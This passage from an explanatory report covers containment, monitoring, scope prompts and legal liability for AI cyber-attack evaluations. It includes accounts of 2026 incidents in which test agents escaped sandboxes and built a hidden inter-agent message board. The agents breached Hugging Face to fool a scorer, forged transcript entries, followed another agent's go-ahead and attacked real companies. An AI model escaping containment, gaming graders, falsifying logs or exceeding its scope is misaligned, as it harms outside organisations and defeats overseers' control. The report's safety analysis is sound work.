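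Researchers may want the full transcripts to check how an agent succeeded, but a transcript containing an unrepaired zero-day is close to a set of instructions for attacking the software's users. The designers can publish the scores immediately and hold back the affected transcripts until a fix is available. Keeping a flaw secret indefinitely to preserve a good test task would be much harder to justify, because someone else could find it at any time. Some of CyberGym's zero-days had been in the software for years.

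### Working through an example

Suppose a university team wants to turn last year's version of the reservation program into a benchmark task. It plans to rent a cloud server, use a commercial AI model and publish the task. During a trial run, the agent finds the planted flaw and a second one that is also in the current version.

| What to check | Who can give permission | The team's position |
|---|---|---|
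| Attacking the website | Whoever controls the server and the data | The team installed the program and invented the members, so it can authorise the attack |
| Using the program | The copyright holder, through the licence | An open-source licence allows the team to run and change it |
| Using the cloud server | The cloud provider | The terms allow tests on the team's own machine but not attempts to overwhelm it, so the team drops that goal |
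| Using the model | The AI company | The team applies for trusted access and describes the test |
| Sharing the exploit | Nobody; the rules depend on the tool and the team's intentions and beliefs | The team publishes the task but gives its own exploit only to researchers it has vetted |
| The second flaw | Nobody, as long as the team tests only its own copy | The team reports it privately and withholds the transcript until there is a fix |

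The agent's scope is the reservation website and its database. It excludes the cloud provider's systems, the AI company's systems and the program's official website. If the old program automatically checks the official website for updates, the team should turn that feature off. The check itself would be harmless, but the agent might treat the address as another target.

If the team copied a real library's database to make the test more realistic, it would need the library's permission and would have to comply with data protection law. Even if the exploit worked on the local copy, the team would need consent from the library that ran the live site, and perhaps from the company hosting it, before trying the exploit there.

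### Where the law is unsettled

American courts have not fully settled whether a written rule can make access unauthorised or whether only a technical barrier, such as a login, can do so, and the Supreme Court left the question open in *Van Buren*. A tester who attacks their own rented server in a way that the cloud provider's terms forbid has plainly broken a contract and may also have broken hacking law. The preamble to the EU directive is clearer, since it rejects criminal liability when a breach of terms of service is the only basis for the case.

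Laws about what people do are hard to apply to AI agents. In the UK, a person who uses an agent can still be liable under the Computer Misuse Act, because the offence of impairing a computer also covers people who cause an act to be done. It is harder to establish what the person intended or knew when the agent chose the target on its own, a problem that arose in 2026. The planned UK defence could leave researchers worse off if they use agents. The Record reports that accredited researchers would have to conduct tests personally, and that the proposals didn't address whether work by an AI system would qualify.

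It is also unclear when an AI system counts as an attack tool. A general-purpose model is hardly "designed or adapted primarily" for crime. A harness built to write exploits is closer to that description, although its makers can argue that it is for authorised testing. The Convention's exclusion should protect them while they use it themselves. The UK rule on supplying tools could apply to them if they released it publicly and expected some users to misuse it.

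A single test can involve several countries' laws. A tester in London might rent a server in Dublin and use a model running in Virginia. The UK Act can apply if either the person or the target computer was in the UK at the time, the EU directive has a similar rule, and the US Act can cover computers abroad. This rarely matters while the agent attacks only the tester's own server, since consent from whoever controls the target counts in all these places. If the agent escapes the sandbox and reaches someone else's computer, the tester may be subject to the laws of several countries.

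## How the tests are kept away from real systems

Testers may attack only machines they control, so they need barriers that keep the agent on those machines. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from AISI, sorts these barriers into three groups. *Tooling* restrictions limit which tools the agent has and whether it can run code. *Host* isolation stops the agent from breaking into the computer that runs the sandbox. *Network* isolation controls which other systems it can contact, including the internet. An agent must run code to build a working exploit, so these benchmarks can't restrict tooling much and depend mainly on host and network isolation.

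The barriers have to be very reliable because testers run many attempts. If a barrier failed in one run out of 100,000 on average, and each run were independent, the chance of at least one failure in the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed would be 76%. Failures often aren't independent, since one wrong setting can affect every run on a machine. Testers therefore need several barriers that don't share a weakness.

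### Containers and virtual machines

Containers are fast and convenient because they share the computer's kernel. They keep an agent in only if that kernel has no flaw the agent can exploit and whoever set up the container gave it no more access than it needs.

Virtual machines don't share a kernel. A program called a *hypervisor* runs underneath and divides the physical computer's hardware among them. An agent that takes over the kernel of its virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor to reach anything outside it. ExploitGym relies on this protection for its kernel tasks. Inside each virtual machine, a second sandbox limits the privileges of the agent's program.

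*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to treat ordinary Docker containers, the most common kind, as insufficient by default. It cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at least a hypervisor, with containers inside the virtual machine to remove privileges the program doesn't need.

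### A sandbox inside a sandbox

SandboxEscapeBench, introduced by Marchand and colleagues, tests whether an agent can get out of a container, so it needs a second barrier in case the agent succeeds. The team runs the agent's container inside a virtual machine and places the flag in the virtual machine's file system. Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, stays outside both layers and sends the agent's commands in. An agent that gets out of the container can read the flag but is still inside the virtual machine.

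This design relies on the outer layer being secure. Marchand and colleagues left no known vulnerabilities there and excluded attacks on the hypervisor from the test, but a strong agent might find an unknown one. The nesting protects only the host, and the agent in this benchmark can connect to the internet, so it could affect outsiders without leaving the virtual machine. A more dangerous test that used this design would need separate network restrictions.

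Nesting takes more work and computing power than a single container, and not every test needs it. AISI's toolkit offers Docker for simple set-ups, Kubernetes (software that manages large numbers of containers) for complex ones, and full virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI's documentation page *Sandboxes* also describes a "local" mode that runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the test software. Testers should use it only if the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox.

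### Separating the agent from the target and the test software

ExploitGym runs the target in a separate container to keep the flag out of the agent's own. Other benchmarks also keep the answers away from the agent. According to Yan, CVE-Bench keeps its reference exploit in a different container from the vulnerable application.

The model usually runs outside the sandbox, on the AI company's servers, so a program has to pass messages between them. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect handles tool calls in its main process and can send only the resulting commands into the sandbox. The sandbox then needs no connection to the AI company. Wang and colleagues instead ran the companies' own coding tools in the agent's container, and those tools presumably needed to connect to the companies' servers.

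Inspect is designed on the assumption that nothing the sandbox sends back can harm the software outside it. AISI acknowledges that agents might one day use this data to attack Inspect's own code and says it is considering defences.

Wang and colleagues also limit each agent's container to 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, so that one agent can't slow down the others. A separate server resets the target when the agent asks. A reset clears only what is inside the sandbox, so if an agent posts something on a public website, later agents may find it, as happened in AISI's tests in July 2026.

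### Blocked networks and local copies

All network traffic from an ExploitGym agent goes through a *proxy*, a program that forwards permitted connections and blocks the rest. By default, the agent can reach only the benchmark's internal network. An *allow-list* adds a few outside addresses so the agent can install standard Ubuntu and Python packages and download the tools for building V8. Wang and colleagues restricted access to reduce security risks and to stop agents from looking up answers.

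The allow-list is safe only if the agent can do no harm at the permitted addresses. The Python packages come from PyPI, a public registry where anyone with an account can upload software. A tester who allows access to such a site should permit downloads but block uploads.

OpenAI used a different arrangement when it ran ExploitGym internally. According to Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, the sandbox was allowed to connect only to an internal proxy that stored copies of open-source packages, so the agent could install software without contacting the internet itself. However, a proxy that fetches new packages needs its own outside connection. The arrangement therefore assumes that the agent can't take control of the proxy, which proved false in July 2026.

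Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to this proxy was "entirely unnecessary". A tester could copy the packages into the sandbox beforehand and allow no outside connection. But it's hard to predict which tools an agent will try to use, and a missing one could lower its score for reasons unrelated to its skill. For the strongest models, closing the route seems worth a slightly low score.

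Security experts interviewed by Alspach in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* think such models may need *air-gapped* testing, on machines with no link to outside networks. An outside evaluator can't fully air-gap a test of a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the model's instructions have to reach the test. But the evaluator can still cut the sandbox off from outside networks and leave only the test software connected.

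Some tests need a copy of a large public system. SCONE-Bench tests attacks on *smart contracts*, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Each task uses a local copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time of a past theft. Yan reports that the agents took a simulated $550 million, but they touched no real money. MHBench similarly emulates 40 company networks of 22 to 50 machines each. Its designers modelled ten of these on real incidents, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax.

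### Logs, live monitoring and separate infrastructure

Testers isolate an agent to restrict what it can do, and monitor it to see what it actually does. Monitoring requires both the transcript and a log of the network connections the agent's machine made. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recommends keeping both.

Records help stop an agent only if someone reads them in time. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes out-of-scope activity that began on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring detected it three days later, on 28 July. A live monitor can act sooner. Kelly describes one that Anthropic adopted in 2026 to check for attempts to escape the test environment or use an unexpected internet connection. When the monitor detects such an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

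A monitor can be wrong about an agent's actions, especially if it relies on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested monitors that review the model's written reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident, because they relied on the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated. Testers who use such monitors should also check where each connection goes, because that check doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

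Developers also keep tests apart from their own sensitive systems. Anthropic, for example, runs its cyber evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to those systems or to customer data. If an agent gets out of the sandbox, this protects the developer and its customers, provided that the test machines hold no passwords or keys that work elsewhere, but it does not protect other organisations. AISI used virtual machines to separate its agents from the rest of its infrastructure, and the agents never tried to break through that separation, but they used their internet access to target third parties.

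### What the agent is told

A *scope statement* tells the agent which systems it may attack, which it must leave alone, and how it may use the internet if it has access. The statement for the tool library might say that the agent has no internet access and must stop and report if it finds a connection to anything outside the scope.

The prompts used in the 2026 incidents didn't fully specify what the agents were allowed to do. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access but didn't say which systems were in scope. OpenAI (2026) describes an AISI prompt that listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but gave no rules for using the open internet. AISI says it wasn't clear before then that models with safety training needed such rules.

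What the agent is told about its internet access also has to be true. An agent that wrongly believes it is offline has a reason to treat every website it reaches as part of the exercise. Anthropic's models reasoned this way in much of what they wrote, although Anthropic later concluded that they had also dismissed good evidence to the contrary.

Even a clear scope statement is a weak barrier. One of Anthropic's later simulated tests was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour on real systems, partly because the newer models took them only after stating that the environment was simulated. But even a much lower rate would be too high for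 a test with no other barrier. AISI likewise argues that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to stay within its limits.

An agent has more reason to go outside the permitted scope if it can't find a solution within it. In some of AISI's July runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage models to break rules, although some agents did so even when they had what they needed. AISI now plans extra checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Those checks can't cover every benchmark. Many ExploitGym tasks have no known solution, and Zero Energy has no intended route, so tests like these need especially strong network isolation.

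An invented target can also have the same name as a real website. Anthropic and OpenAI each report a test in which this happened. To avoid it, designers can check whether anyone has registered the name, or use an address ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. The agent may recognize from such an address that it is in a test, but the address won't lead to a real company if the network barrier fails.

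### Agreeing who checks the connection

When a developer hires an outside evaluator, one may assume that the other has cut off the internet. Anthropic attributes its models' unintended access to such a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular. The written agreement should name who will test the connection. That person should test it from the machine the agent will use, because a setting that looks correct in a configuration file may not work.

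Siddik proposes a procedure that would make this routine. Before a run, the testers write down its goal and scope, list the agent's tools, login details and every route out of the environment, and then test those routes. They also decide who can pause the run and who must notify anyone affected. OpenAI's plans for reviewing its work with outside testers address similar questions, including when to allow internet access or reduced safeguards and when to stop. Having one named person responsible for each check matters more than the details.

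### Realism against isolation

Isolation makes a test less like a real attack, because human attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation and look up known flaws. AISI allowed internet access in its July tests to measure what models could do under similar conditions. A model that fails in a sealed sandbox might succeed with a search engine, so a developer who relies on the sealed test could underestimate the danger.

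There is little published evidence on how much access helps. Yan reports that in the 2024 Cybench tests, web search or a more flexible command line raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20%, or one extra task out of 40. The same additions lowered GPT-4o's score. Today's models are much better at using tools and may gain more. But internet access can spoil a result by letting an agent look up the solution.

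Anthropic points out that tests commonly include realistic companies and systems, so an agent that reaches a real company can't tell from its appearance that it has left the exercise. As targets become more realistic, testers can rely less on the agent to notice such a mistake.

AISI requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. This seems right, since local copies of the packages, documents or services a task requires can often provide most of the benefit. If a test needs the live internet, for example to measure how well an agent researches a target, evaluators can limit which sites the agent can reach and monitor the run in real time.

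Disabling safeguards makes the sandbox more important, because a public model's misuse filters can block an attack even if the user has set up the sandbox badly. Programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber leave the model's safety training in place, but some developers also test "helpful-only" versions that lack it. Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the 2026 incidents, and that testing without filters is safe only with proper containment.

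Testers can measure a model's full ability while running a monitor that blocks only connections leaving the test network, because the monitor doesn't affect an agent that stays in scope. An ordinary misuse filter reacts to the attack itself, so it would also block attacks on the permitted target, and the test would understate the model's ability.

### What authors publish and what they hold back

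Published tasks let other researchers check a benchmark and repeat its results, but they may also help attackers. Wang and colleagues used only flaws that had a fix, and they promise to withhold material on any new flaw until a fix is available or 90 days have passed. The time limit pressures slow maintainers, but it allows publication while users are still exposed. That risk matters more now that agents can write some exploits in under an hour.

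Benchmark authors have to decide separately whether to publish their solutions. Marchand and colleagues used theirs to check that the whole test worked, but a published solution can end up in training data or help someone attack unpatched computers. Authors can reduce both risks by publishing the task and sharing the solution only with reviewers, though everyone else must then trust that the solution works.

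Marchand and colleagues published 18 tasks and the software for the outer sandbox, but kept a test set private. They argue that the tasks give attackers no new capability, because the weaknesses are either well known or artificial. They also point out that people can already run such tests without a second sandbox, so publishing a safer design should reduce the danger. This is a good argument for releasing the sandbox, but the case for releasing the tasks is weaker, because automatically graded exercises can also be used to train a model to attack. Siddik's survey lists one suite, CTF-Dojo, as an environment for both training and evaluation. The private test set keeps the scores meaningful but doesn't prevent training on the published tasks.

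The case for publishing containment software is stronger, since it mainly helps people run tests safely. AISI has released Inspect and an engineering guide so that each team doesn't have to build the same infrastructure from scratch. It has also helped CAISI and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools. A flaw in shared software could weaken many testers' sandboxes at once, but more people are also looking for flaws.

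## The 2026 breaches of real systems during testing, and who is liable

The isolation around cyber tests failed in two ways in 2026. OpenAI's agents got past the barriers during runs of ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's agents could reach the internet because a mistake had left their test machines connected to it. In both cases the agents attacked organisations that had not agreed to take part in the tests.

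### From a package store to Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents got out through the internal package store they installed software from. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the problem began in training runs in May. An agent that was missing a file left a note in the store, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately.

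| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run but advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The store fails under the agents' activity. Responders find that someone has gained administrator rights, and rebuild it |
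| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
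| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. The leaders who dealt with the July failure did not know about the message board, and the rebuild wiped it only as a side effect. They closed the flaws they knew about, but the resumed tests included a model that had trained while agents were using the board. Its agents soon found another, previously unknown flaw in the store.

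At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's private code, but nobody accepted or released it. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

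Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder itself. OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it ended, when a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems triggered an alert. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

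### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents did not necessarily solve the other 700 as the designers intended, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark checked only the flag, not which flaw the agent had used. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to find the board and join in.

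OpenAI first said the agents had wanted ExploitGym solutions. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and found a different motive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate valid flags without attacking anything. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on how they got the flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

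OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. This suggests that agents influence each other strongly, but these agents were already using a forbidden channel, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent working normally would join if invited.

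Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release this model.

The agents' reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. One refused to join because it was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated for the same reason, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. That agent had no authority to permit access to Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI concedes that its models did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

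Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they noticed were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says in its technical report that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differed from the transcripts OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues. Anyone investigating a future incident will need records that the agent can't alter.

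The investigation is the best evidence of why the agents acted as they did, but it had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't query the main model, and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they disclosed any important removals. They took no payment but received free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so their report doesn't establish whether the company was careless.

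### How three Anthropic models behaved on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The prompts had described the environment as an offline simulation.

A fourth incident came to light in August, in transcripts the search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber tests, and found no other case as serious. It has not studied the January run as closely as the others.

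The table compares the three models from the first disclosure.

| Model | What happened | How it interpreted signs that the target was real | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it | Continued in all four runs |
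| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | It considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model (one run) | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It first took the internet for a replica, then realised the target was real | Stopped |

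In July, Anthropic saw a possible trend of newer models being more likely to stop an attack, since the newest of the three models, an internal one, was the only one that did. It warned that three isolated incidents could not establish a trend, and its later experiments made the pattern look weaker. When researchers re-ran the internal model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

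Anthropic also withdrew its early explanation that the models had attacked real companies because they believed the targets were simulated. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. The text Mythos 5 generated during the run clearly identified the system as real in only about 1% of cases.

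Believing the internet was real might not have changed what Mythos 5 did. In another experiment, researchers reran it from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the reruns.

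By contrast, Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but almost never raised doubts about whether it had permission to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A clear scope statement might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but would have been less reliable against Mythos 5.

### Broken barriers and an open connection

OpenAI's incident is stronger evidence of what AI agents can do than Anthropic's. OpenAI's models defeated working controls using previously unknown flaws, then attacked a professionally run company for days. Anthropic's models needed only basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and could already reach the internet.

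Anthropic initially used this difference to argue that its incidents were mainly operational failures. A sealed network would have prevented them. The open connection explains how the models reached outside systems, but not why some kept attacking after they had good reason to stop. Anthropic later gave more weight to that behaviour, which it described as biased reasoning and recklessness. It still distinguishes its incidents from OpenAI's because each of its models worked alone and none tried to hide what it had done.

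Anthropic's failure was harder to notice. Neither of the two affected companies it had reached by 30 July had detected the activity, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents it had disclosed. That seems fair, since Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. However, OpenAI had more warnings before the damage occurred, and people there had seen some of them.

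### Why a prosecution would be difficult

None of the affected organisations had consented, so the access was unauthorised. That alone doesn't make either company guilty of a crime, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional access. Both companies say their agents' attacks on outside systems were unintended, and the published evidence supports this.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins made a similar argument in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saying that people can be convicted only if they knowingly hacked a system. He also complained that OpenAI's announcement read more like publicity than an admission of fault.

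The companies would not be guilty under the Act merely because they knew of a serious risk that an agent would escape from its sandbox and ignored it. That would be reckless, but the Act's offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer.

The closest old precedent is *United States v. Morris*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 to expose weak security. He did not mean to cause damage, but the program copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the country. The court upheld his conviction because the law at the time required prosecutors to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage.

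*Morris* would undermine a defence that a company hadn't expected its agent to do so much harm, but it doesn't remove the need to prove that someone intended the access. Morris himself deliberately sent his program into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI sent its agents to attack targets inside its own test environment, and Anthropic thought its agents couldn't reach the internet.

A tester who told an AI agent to break into a stranger's server would have little chance of escaping liability by blaming the agent, because federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

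OpenAI's early warnings are the strongest evidence a prosecutor would have. By 27 June its responders knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network. If staff had also known that agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue, it would be much easier to argue that the company intended the access. The published timeline doesn't show that they did. OpenAI reconstructed much of what the agents had done only after the attack, including their use of other people's Hugging Face credentials in May.

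The White House can't close this gap on its own. An executive order like the June 2026 one on frontier models can direct prosecutors to prioritise certain cases, but it can't change the intent requirement that Congress wrote into the Act.

*Amazon v. Perplexity*, which Amazon filed in November 2025, also has limited bearing on test accidents. Perplexity's AI agent shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts, with their permission but against Amazon's wishes. The dispute is largely about whose permission counts, and Perplexity had designed its agent to use sites such as Amazon. The case may help determine when a company is responsible for access by its agent, but it won't determine what happens when an agent goes somewhere its developer never meant it to go.

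### Negligence and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Negligence fits these incidents better because it doesn't require intent. A victim normally has to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused it a loss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some private lawsuits but excludes claims for the negligent design of hardware or software, so a negligence claim would normally rest on state law.

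The case against OpenAI would be that it resumed dangerous tests three days after its agents had brought down the package store, without monitoring their reasoning or understanding the earlier warnings. OpenAI could reply that it had tested the sandbox, repaired the flaws it knew about, and could not have predicted that hundreds of separate agents would cooperate through a new flaw. The first argument seems stronger, because even without predicting the exact flaw, OpenAI could have foreseen that agents which had already reached the internet through this store might do it again.

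Anthropic had less warning but also took fewer precautions, since neither it nor Irregular noticed that the machines were online. A simple connection test would probably have revealed this. The two companies could dispute how to divide the blame, and Anthropic could point to the victims' weak passwords. In many US states, a victim's carelessness reduces its compensation but doesn't necessarily defeat its claim.

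Loss may be harder to prove than carelessness. Courts often refuse compensation in negligence cases when the loss is purely financial, with no injury or damage to property. Hugging Face's main loss may be the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, and a court would have to decide whether that cost can be compensated. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, responded to the attack by asking OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and for the details of the hack.

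Other parties then filed at least two lawsuits. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants a court order to prevent further attacks. OpenAI called the claim completely without merit.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out LASST's legal argument. California's computer crime law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to do so. LASST combines this with a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars a company from defending itself by claiming that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

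LASST must still prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, even though the newer law removes one excuse. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes LASST's claim that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control. The warnings in May and June support this claim, but OpenAI could have known that agents had misused a package store and reached the internet without knowing that they were inside Hugging Face in July. Under the newer law, OpenAI can also still dispute whether it could have foreseen the harm.

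Another difficulty for LASST is that the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. California's computer crime law lets owners and lessees of the affected computers or data sue, so LASST may need to sue under a different law. A court could reject the suit for that reason without deciding whether OpenAI acted lawfully.

California has also sued OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 16 November, in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, that OpenAI complained the state appeared to be singling it out. The complaint has some basis, because Anthropic's models had also entered real companies' systems. But the incidents differed greatly in scale and in how much warning the companies had, and another company's failure would not excuse OpenAI's.

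### The gap in British law

British law has a similar gap, because the basic hacking offence requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised. The more serious offence of impairing a computer can cover someone who was reckless about the damage, but only if they knew the act was unauthorised. A tester who carelessly let an agent escape, and learned of the attack only afterwards, would probably have committed neither offence.

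The UK's own testing incident was a harder case because AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access before the model took unauthorised actions online in July, whereas Anthropic's models were online by mistake. Still, a tester can intend an agent to use the internet without knowing that it will break into particular systems. A tester who watched a break-in and failed to stop it would be in a weaker position.

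A victim in the UK could try to sue for negligence but would have the same difficulty recovering purely financial losses. The government could close the gap in criminal law by making it an offence to run dangerous agents without adequate containment. This would put the duty on the people who design the test, and courts would not have to decide what they knew about each of the agent's actions. But it might discourage small research groups from testing models at all, unless the law specified which precautions were sufficient.

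### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the package store from the test environment. On 25 July it stopped both training and using the internal model that carried out most of the attack. It also paused some training of models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold.

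OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It also requires monitoring of the written reasoning in every evaluation and reinforcement learning run where a model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule could have led responders to pause the run on 27 June, when they confirmed that the activity was real but let the run continue.

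OpenAI also plans to change its training to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These changes address the causes more directly than a stronger sandbox would. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

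A simpler precaution may also help: testers could add instructions like those in OpenAI's public ChatGPT product, without turning on the filters that block hacking. The original evaluation had used much lighter instructions. When OpenAI recreated the situation with ChatGPT's instructions and harness, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI developed this test after the incident, so the result may not carry over to new situations.

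Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations, and paused outside tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for its partners. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes those rules. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. Before the real test, partners should have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access. They must also monitor each run live and end it if the agent leaves its scope.

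Prompts must now give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if the connection is open by mistake, but it can lose its effect during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

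Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that every task is solvable in principle, which nobody can yet do for many ExploitGym tasks. Leaving out the tasks that no model has solved would remove the hardest part of the benchmark, where a stronger model would show its advantage. Testers could instead keep those tasks and give agents an acceptable way to report that they can't find a solution, while keeping the other protections in place.

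Both companies have accepted some outside scrutiny. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and covers staff interviews and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check part of its account. OpenAI released a fuller account of its incident, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the company's report omits the prompt it gave the agents. Without the prompt, readers can't tell how clearly OpenAI told the agents what they were allowed to attack.

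## What the scores show about the growth of capability

Two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the best agent tested on Cybench solved 17.5% of its contest puzzles. Claude Mythos Preview's official score on ExploitGym in May 2026 was also 17.5%, although it was a far stronger model attacking real software. Comparing percentages from different benchmarks therefore doesn't measure growth. Giving successive models the same test, ideally under the same conditions, provides better evidence.

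### Following the same tests over time

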